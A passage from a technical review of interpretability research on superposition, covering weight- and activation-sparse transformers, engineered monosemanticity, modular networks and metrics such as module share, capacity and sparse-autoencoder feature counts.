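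Such circuits can fail where the full model succeeds. Drori pruned a model on sentences with two people of opposite genders, where the correct pronoun refers to the first person. A circuit can solve these by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%. Many pruned circuits gave it a probability near zero, which suggests they used the second method.

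Part of the problem is normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. After pruning removes most of the signal, normalisation amplifies what is left, so a few nodes can have an effect that originally required many. Circuits became much larger when Drori kept the full model's scaling.

These tests don't carry over exactly to the original circuits. Drori set removed nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits than fixing them at their averages. He suspects that using averages might have given more faithful circuits. The correct prediction about long lists is also good evidence that the bracket circuit reflects the full model. Still, Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits would not pass a stricter test, in which irrelevant nodes can take any value they normally have. Drori objects to the pruning method. The sparse models themselves could be easier to understand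 even if pruning sometimes finds the wrong circuits.

### Testing single weights on all kinds of text

One way to avoid the problem is to study the full model without choosing a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time and recorded where in ordinary text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is a digit".

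To score a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only on digits leaves an increase of 0.0001, that recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere except on digits leaves an increase of 0.0009, that recovers only 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.9. A weight counted as interpretable if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text.

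| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the nonzero weights sampled from each model's MLPs. The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match the strictest test. Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. The choice of language model changed the percentages by up to 30 points but didn't change the order of the four models.

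The results support sparse training, and they do not rely on pruned circuits. But even in the best model, about 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Some may have failed because the rules mostly used one or two neighbouring tokens, and such rules cannot describe a weight that depends on meaning or on something much earlier in the text.

A rule also describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron that responds mainly to numbers and has nine nonzero incoming weights. Different weights mattered for numbers with one, two or three digits, so "detects numbers" is a reasonable label but leaves out several more specific parts.

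### Limiting how many neurons are active

Sparsity can also apply to activity, so that the weights stay dense but only a few neurons in a layer can be active at once. *TopK Language Models* (2025) did this in selected layers of a transformer by keeping only the k largest activations. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) used the same rule in every MLP of a small model trained on children's stories. Their main model has 8,192 neurons per MLP and keeps eight active for each token, or about 1 in 1,000.

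An automated test measured how interpretable the neurons were. For each of 100 neurons, a language model wrote a description based on the passages that activated the neuron most. The model then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in each of 20 new passages, half of which activated it. Random guessing gives a score of 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per MLP | Active neurons | Score |
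|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, smallest | 256 | No limit | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

This comparison helps show whether extra width or sparse activity makes neurons cleaner, which the experiments on routed experts left open. Widening the dense model from 1,024 to 8,192 neurons raised the score by only 0.06, which is within the error ranges. Limiting activity at 8,192 neurons, without any routing, raised it by another 0.20.

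The limit on activity makes the model less accurate at a given width. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and limits, and summarised their losses as

loss ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons divided by 256 and K is the number that may be active. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%. Making the layer 2.3 times as wide cancels this, because 2.3^0.038 and 8^0.015 are both about 1.03. But width isn't free. Without a router, the layer has to compute all its neurons before it can choose the most active ones. At the largest width and strictest limit, 23% of the neurons were also almost never active.

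Limiting activity may still take less compute than limiting weights. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) placed a sparsely active layer before every MLP and used an expert-like hierarchy to search for its active features efficiently. They estimate that training a 1.3-billion-parameter model this way takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as training a dense model of similar ability. The comparison with weight-sparse transformers is rough because the models differ in size and training data.

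The automated score may miss a neuron's rarer meanings, because the test favoured passages where the neuron was strongly active. Ordinary neurons may also be more useful than their low scores suggest. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control how an ordinary language model matches verbs to subjects. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested how well single units detect concepts, using 113 tasks and eight ordinary language models. Neurons did at least as well as the features of transcoders, which are wide, sparsely active networks trained to imitate an MLP. In Gemma 2 2B, neurons scored 0.851 and transcoder features 0.780, where 0.5 is chance. Some neurons in a dense network can therefore be good detectors even if most are hard to describe.

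### Watching compression make neurons polysemantic

Korznikov and colleagues used the Sparse Transformer's clean neurons to test where polysemantic neurons come from. They took one of its MLPs, with 8,192 neurons, and trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate it. The small MLP reproduced the large one's output with a relative squared error of about 8%.

They then measured which small-MLP neurons were active when each large-MLP neuron was. About 20 small-MLP neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with each large-MLP neuron, and about 150 large-MLP neurons accounted for 80% of the activity of each small-MLP neuron. These numbers are roughly consistent, since 8,192 large-MLP neurons with 20 partners each make about 164,000 pairs, or 160 for each of the 1,024 small-MLP neurons. One small-MLP neuron combined parts of the body, expressions of time and two patterns involving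 the words "they" and "together".

The mixing had some structure. Each small-MLP neuron's weights resembled a weighted average of the weights of the neurons it replaced, with a cosine similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.15 when the matches were shuffled. Neurons that were often active together in the large MLP tended to share neurons in the small one, much as correlated features shared directions in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues.

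This is more realistic than a toy model, because the features came from training on text. But the sparse model could still have superposition. Its 8,192 neurons all write to a residual stream with 256 dimensions. If each neuron represents a different feature, those features have an average capacity of at most 1/32 in the stream, so they overlap there even though they are separated in the hidden layer.

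Korznikov and colleagues also used the known neurons to test a sparse autoencoder, which they gave the correct number of directions and active features. The neurons' true output directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.465 with the closest directions the autoencoder learned. A transcoder, which also uses the MLP's input, reached 0.709.

### Steering training to a different solution

Sometimes a network has enough neurons to separate its features, but training doesn't separate them. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) describe an early attempt to make neurons monosemantic in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. They compressed 512 sparse features into 64 numbers and trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recover them. They activated one feature at a time and counted a neuron as monosemantic if one feature produced more than 99.9% of its total response.

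Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss, but some had mostly polysemantic neurons. In the network with the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one monosemantic neuron. So polysemantic neurons gave no advantage in this task.

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which filter out interference, as in Elhage and colleagues' toy model. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/8, so a bias of −0.2 sets a typical false signal to zero but reduces a true signal of 1 only to 0.8.

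Jermyn and colleagues therefore started every bias near −1. At first no neuron was active, so the network could not learn. They slowly shrank the biases toward zero until neurons began to respond, then stopped for the second half of training. This produced mostly monosemantic neurons at every learning rate, without raising the loss. An L1 penalty on the activations worked about as well when they chose its strength carefully.

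A small group of polysemantic neurons always remained, about as many as the input had dimensions. Together these neurons passed on a rough copy of the input, which the network used to adjust its answers. On a harder task, the negative biases worked only when the learning rate was high or the biases shrank more slowly.

Adding neurons also helped. The loss fell until there was about one neuron per feature. Beyond that, adding more mostly increased the number of monosemantic neurons and used more compute. With 256 to 512 neurons, the negative biases slightly raised the loss. Making neurons monosemantic therefore raises the loss least when a layer has spare neurons, which a crowded layer in a language model may not have.

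### Where the connections go

Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the compute that wide layers need by removing random connections before training. Even modest sparsity raised the loss considerably, and dense layers did better for the same compute. In this task every feature is spread over all 64 inputs. If a neuron is connected to only 16 of them, the typical overlap between features is 1/4 instead of 1/8, so the neuron has more interference to filter out.

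Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, had more success by splitting neurons after some training. They replaced each neuron with two or four smaller ones, divided its inputs among them, and removed the smallest weights to keep the number of nonzero weights the same, then trained the network further. This comparison nearly separates the effect of the number of connections from the effect of their placement.

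In the first test, the input has 32 bits in eight groups of four, and the answer is "yes" if all four bits in at least one group are on. A dense network with eight neurons reached 78.7% accuracy. Splitting every neuron in two raised this to 88.7% when the split was random and to 99.4% when it kept each group of bits together. All three networks had the same number of nonzero weights.

They estimate that a random split into two leaves two particular groups together on the same smaller neuron only 1/128 as often as before. The same reasoning explains why random splits do worse than informed ones. A random split keeps all four bits of a particular group together in only about one neuron in eight, so some groups may have no neuron that can detect them completely.

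Accuracy rose along with the capacity of the features. Splitting helped most when a network had few neurons for many features. The first network already had as many neurons as groups, so it could have given each group its own neuron, but training had not found that solution. The same happened in the toy models of Jermyn and colleagues.

On photographs, Kong and colleagues didn't know the true features, so they grouped inputs with similar patterns of weights. Networks split this way beat the dense network but did only about as well as networks split at random, which weakens the case for building modules around estimated features. How the inputs were divided still mattered, because networks whose smaller neurons had overlapping inputs generally did worse than networks without overlap that had the same number of neurons and weights.

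Placement also affects the kind of structure that forms. In *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, modular networks trained with L1 regularization had disordered weights, unlike those trained with spatial constraints.

### How the limits differ

Suppose two layers of 4,000 neurons each have 16 million weights between them. Keeping 1 weight in 1,000 leaves 16,000, an average of four incoming connections per neuron, in whichever positions prove most useful during training. If only four neurons in the first layer can be active at once, 16,000 weights also matter for each input to the network, but they can be different weights for different inputs. Dividing the layers into four separate blocks leaves 4 million weights, so each neuron still has 1,000 incoming connections. To be as sparse as the other two methods, each block would have to shrink to four neurons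 per layer.

Limiting the number of connections penalizes neurons that combine many inputs. Limiting activity penalizes spreading one feature over many neurons. Limiting where connections go keeps features in different blocks from combining, but neurons can still mix features freely within a block.

None of these limits directly stops two features from sharing a neuron. As the L1 penalty example showed, two features can need just as many connections whether they share a neuron or not. If they never occur together, they need only one active neuron at a time in either case. Features are more likely to separate when there are spare neurons and separation lowers the loss. The Sparse Transformer had eight times as many neurons as a dense model with the same loss, and the networks of Kong and colleagues gained neurons when they were split. Dividing a layer into blocks provides extra neurons only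 if designers use the weights they save to widen the layer.

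## Measuring whether superposition fell or moved

Modular training could give each feature its own neuron, move the overlap between features into individual modules, leave features spread across modules, or make the network drop some features. Distinguishing these outcomes requires measuring features, but most studies of modular training have measured weights, accuracy and circuits.

### Why clusterability scores don't help

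A clusterability score depends only on the weights, so it doesn't measure how features overlap. It is even weaker evidence about superposition when the network was trained to raise it. Golechha and colleagues raised their score to nearly 1 in every kind of network they tested, which mainly shows that gradient descent can move weight to chosen positions. A strong enough penalty would probably do this whatever happened to the features.

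Weights can also be dense when the task has separate parts. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes networks trained with noise that grows with each neuron's activity. A gap in the eigenvalues of the connectivity gives the number of modules. With four separate modules, the fourth eigenvalue is near 0 and the fifth is near 1. Networks trained to compute four independent nonlinear functions became modular. But a linear network trained to copy four inputs to four outputs learned dense weights without modules, even though each output depended only on its own input.

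### Four quantities to measure

Suppose researchers know the direction wᵢ of every feature in a layer. They can then calculate four quantities that together separate the outcomes.

The *module share* of feature i in module M is the fraction of its squared length that lies on M's neurons:

share = Σₙ wₙᵢ² / ‖wᵢ‖², summed over the neurons n in M

A feature's largest share in any module is 1 if the whole feature lies in one module, and 1/k if it is spread evenly over k modules.

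*Capacity* measures how much features overlap. Unlike module share, it doesn't depend on which neurons carry them.

The *number of features represented* depends on what counts as represented. Shi and colleagues define a related measure, the packing degree, as the largest number of overlapping features that a single decoder can recover to a stated accuracy, divided by the number of dimensions. It depends on the type of decoder. For two rare features stored in opposite directions on one neuron, the packing degree is 2 if the decoder can be nonlinear, but 0 if it must be linear and recover more than half of each feature's variance. A linear probe can therefore fail to find a feature that the network still represents.

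The *number of features per neuron* can be defined as

(Σᵢ wₙᵢ²)² / Σᵢ wₙᵢ⁴

This is 1 if neuron n carries a single feature, 2 if it carries two equally, and 1.8 if it carries one with weight 1 and another with weight 0.71.

### What each outcome looks like

The document-sorting network from the first section has neurons 1 and 2 in module A and neurons 3 and 4 in module B. In the relocated case, each module stores two common features on a neuron each and a rare one equally on both. Rotating neuron 1 with neuron 3 and neuron 2 with neuron 4 by 45° gives the spread case, where half of each feature's squared length lies in each module. (Some activations are then negative, so this describes the layer before its activation function.)

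Four neurons can't give each of six features its own dimension, so in the two cases without superposition or dropped features, the ordinary network has only the four common features.

| Outcome | Largest module share | Capacity of represented features | Features represented | Features per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per neuron | 1 | 1 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| Separate features, rotated within modules | 1 | 1 | 4 of 4 | 2 |
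| Relocated superposition | 1 | 0.5 to 0.67 | 6 of 6 | 1.8 |
| Features spread across modules | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.67 | 6 of 6 | 3.6 |
| Rare features dropped | 1 | 1 | 4 of 6 | 1 |

Clusterability could be 1 in every row. Relocated and spread features have the same capacities because rotation doesn't change overlaps, but their module shares differ. The network with one feature per neuron and the network that dropped two features differ only in how many of the original features they represent.

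Average capacity can make dropping features look like an improvement. Across all six features, it is 0.61 when superposition is relocated and 0.67 when the network drops two features and gives each of the other four its own dimension.

Module shares also need a baseline. For a random direction across four modules of 16 neurons each, the largest share is about 0.34, rather than the 0.25 of an even split, because one module always gets more than the others by chance. With 256 neurons per module, the baseline is about 0.27.

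### Sparse autoencoders

In a real network, nobody knows the feature directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder estimates them from activation vectors x:

z = ReLU(Wx + b),  x′ = Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

Each entry of z is called a latent, and dᵢ is its direction. Training usually minimises ‖x − x′‖² plus an L1 penalty on z. Researchers can then use dᵢ to calculate module shares, capacities and features per neuron.

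Another test is to train one autoencoder on the whole layer and one on each module. In the example, ideal autoencoders for the two modules would find three features each if superposition was relocated, but six each if the features are spread across modules. An ideal whole-layer autoencoder would find six in both cases. Module shares have to come from the whole-layer autoencoder, because every direction in a single module's autoencoder has a share of 1 by definition.

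*A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) compares one autoencoder with four smaller ones, but it doesn't test whether superposition fell or moved, because it divides the examples by subject rather than the neurons by module. Each small autoencoder had 256 latents and only about 50 training examples. Even the large one had only 1,024 latents for 4,096 dimensions, so it couldn't find more features than dimensions.

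Sparse autoencoders have several known problems:

- *Splitting.* A larger autoencoder may divide one feature among several latents. If a feature with its own dimension becomes two latents with nearly the same direction, each appears to have a capacity of about 1/2. The layer then seems to have superposition that isn't there.
- *Weak evaluations.* Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. Random directions are spread across modules, so a poor autoencoder could make a modular layer look mixed.
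- *Wrong directions.* As Korznikov and colleagues found, even an autoencoder with the correct number of latents may learn directions far from the true ones.

### The effective number of features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, turned autoencoder activations into a single count. Let pᵢ be latent i's share of the total activation over many inputs. The effective number of features is

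F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Ten equally active latents give F = 10. By this measure, a layer is in superposition if F is greater than its number of neurons. In a test on 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into five neurons, the results from autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values from the models' known weights.

The count, F, depends on the autoencoder's settings. For a layer with 64 neurons, Bereska and colleagues varied the number of latents from 32 to 1,024. With a moderate L1 penalty, F levelled off as latents were added. With a weak penalty it kept growing because latents split, and with a very strong one the autoencoder suppressed features. In an early MLP layer of Pythia-70m, about 21,000 latents were active but F was 5,600, although a chart in the same paper gives about 10,000. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F only to compare networks under identical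 settings.

F can also fail to reveal dropped features, because rare ones contribute little to it. Suppose the four common features in the document example are each on 20% of the time and the two rare ones 1% of the time, all with equal strength. F is then 4.4, and dropping both rare features lowers it only to 4. If features are directions, six independent ones need six dimensions to avoid interference, however rare they are. An F of 4.4 would then be too low to be the smallest number of neurons that could hold the features without interference, which is how Bereska and colleagues interpret F. F is also the same for relocated and spread features, because it doesn't depend on their directions.

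Research on dropout shows why features per neuron and the number of features need separate measurements. Marshall and Kirchner (2024) had found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, since features have to spread over several neurons to survive. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced F, the number of features the layer represents, by up to half. Neurons can therefore become harder to interpret while the layer represents fewer features.

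### Probes with one neuron or many

Probes test for concepts that researchers choose in advance. For each probe, Herbst and colleagues chose the neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without the concept. Comparing one-neuron and many-neuron probes shows roughly how widely a concept is spread across neurons. Comparing a probe limited to one module with one that can use the whole layer would give a rough estimate of that module's share of the concept.

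These probes measure how well features align with neurons, so they can do well when there is superposition and badly when there is none. In the relocated case, neuron 1 activates at 1 for a French document, 0.71 for a legal one and 1.71 for one that is both. A threshold of 0.85 detects French perfectly, even though the neuron is polysemantic and the features overlap. If four features are instead at right angles but each is spread evenly over four neurons, every neuron responds in the same way to at least two features, so a one-neuron probe does badly. A probe on all four neurons separates the features completely because there is no superposition.

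Herbst and colleagues interpret good one-neuron probes in experts as a sign of reduced superposition, but acknowledge that some superposition probably remains. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) found a similar advantage for experts on features related to personalisation, and presents this as verification that experts are monosemantic. Both studies matched models by the number of parameters active at once, which leaves the mixture-of-experts models with many more neurons in total.

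A probe can also succeed by reading a correlated feature. If French documents in the test set are often legal ones, a module that represents only legal language will seem to represent French to some extent.

### Comparing an ordinary network with a modular one

To find dropped features, researchers have to compare the modular network with an ordinary one. Common similarity scores for raw activations are unsuitable for this. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, showed that these scores depend on how each network packs its features as well as on which features it has. If two networks store the same n features in m neurons along independent random directions, two of the most common scores are about m/(m + n), which is only about 0.2 for 1,000 features and 256 neurons. Two networks that share only some of their features can score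 higher if they compress them less.

Comparing recovered features instead of raw activations removed much of this effect in their experiments. The same approach could show which of an ordinary network's features survive modular training, as long as both autoencoders have the same settings.

### Controls for a fair test

Networks should be compared at equal loss, because one that performs worse may simply represent less. In the dropout experiment, accuracy fell along with F. The best comparison is a curve of superposition against loss for a range of penalty strengths. Rossigneux and Haroun came close to equal performance with the clusterability penalty. They describe it as damaging accuracy, but in their main results accuracy fell by only about one percentage point on ImageNet-100 (57.7% against 58.8%) and did not fall on CIFAR-100 (49.0% against 47.8%, within the variation between runs).

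Ordinary networks should have the same number of weights of meaningful size as the modular ones, for example after pruning. Otherwise, the benefits of having fewer connections may be mistaken for benefits of grouping them.

*Equal width.* Researchers should match the number of active neurons as well as the nominal width. If a penalty leaves 100 of 400 neurons active, they should also compare the network with an ordinary one of 100 neurons. Width can also reverse an effect. When Bereska and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST images altered to fool the networks, F fell in those with 8 to 32 neurons and rose in those with 128 to 512.

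The task also has to produce superposition. When Bereska and colleagues compressed transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, the number of effective features, F, never exceeded the number of dimensions. Reversal needed about 12 features and sorting about 10, and narrower networks failed at the task instead of overlapping their features. Similar algorithmic tasks may therefore be poor tests of whether modules reduce superposition.

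*Arbitrary groups.* Researchers should divide the ordinary network into arbitrary groups and run the same tests on them. Rossigneux and Haroun did this with four groups per layer. They assigned each class of image to the group that responded to it most strongly, then removed one group at a time:

| Network | Layer | Accuracy drop, group's own classes | Accuracy drop, other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
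| Ordinary, arbitrary groups | 2 | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Clusterability penalty | 2 | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
| Routed groups | 2 | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary, arbitrary groups | 3 | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Clusterability penalty | 3 | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Routed groups | 3 | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |

The drops are in percentage points. Even arbitrary groups mattered more for their own classes, because each class is assigned the group most active for it. Without this control, the routed groups in layer 2 would look specialised, even though they barely differ from arbitrary ones on this test. The comparison isn't exact, since the routed network uses only one group per image.

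With the clusterability penalty, the difference was about twice as large as for arbitrary groups, which is some evidence of specialisation. But one or two clusters accounted for most of the classes, especially in layer 3. Another test found almost no effect from the penalty. Knowing which group was most active gave 0.036 nats of information about the class in the ordinary network, 0.049 with the penalty and 0.649 with routing, out of a possible 1.39.

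Measuring activity doesn't show whether a module is needed, but removing the module tests this. In the tanh networks that Saha and colleagues studied, 30% of neurons seemed specialised for one of two tasks, but removing such neurons produced no double dissociation. Removing modules can also help distinguish features spread across modules from those that lie in one. In the document example, removing module A eliminates the French feature if it lies only in A, but just weakens it if it is spread across modules.

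Removing a module can't distinguish superposition that has moved from one feature per neuron, because the module's features disappear either way. But removal can test for duplication across modules. Golechha and colleagues turned off all but one module in a layer of the modular GPT-2. For 80% of examples, no single module could predict the right answer, which counts against the duplication suggested by their other GPT-2 chart.

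### What the main studies measured

| Study | Module share | Capacity or overlap | Features represented | Features per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filan and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Golechha and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Rossigneux and Haroun | No | No | No | No |
| Liu, Gan and Tegmark | No | No | No | By inspection, on small tasks |
| Achterberg and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes, for task variables |
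| Béna and Goodman | Only for whole digits | No | No | No |
| Herbst and colleagues | No | No | No | Indirectly, with probes |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | Not reported | Yes | Yes | No |

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured superposition inside modules created by a clusterability or wiring-length penalty. The closest work is by Chaudhari and colleagues, who studied toy mixtures of experts, where the features are known and so no autoencoder is needed.

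In the smaller comparison, the dense model divided a total capacity of about six among 10 features, and the mixture divided about the same capacity among 8. If no feature was in more than one expert, the average capacity per represented feature rose from 0.60 to 0.75, but only because the mixture represented fewer features. All the remaining overlap was within experts, so the mixture both dropped features and relocated superposition. The larger comparison doesn't meet the equal-loss condition, because the mixtures had higher loss than the dense model.

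Chaudhari and colleagues also checked whether features lined up with the router's choices. In models with ten experts, each expert handled about 10% of inputs on average. If an expert had exactly one feature free of superposition, the router chose that expert 18% of the time when the feature was on and 67% of the time when only that feature was on. Initializing the weights to assign features to experts raised these figures to 24% and 100%. So the few features with a dimension to themselves mostly had their own expert too, at least when they occurred alone.

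A similar experiment could test modules that are always active. Korznikov and colleagues trained a small MLP to imitate a large, mostly interpretable one. Adding a clusterability penalty when training the small MLP would let researchers track where the large MLP's features went and estimate all four quantities directly. Comparing the result with the same small MLP trained with an L1 penalty instead, at equal loss and sparsity, would separate the effect of modules from the effect of having fewer connections.
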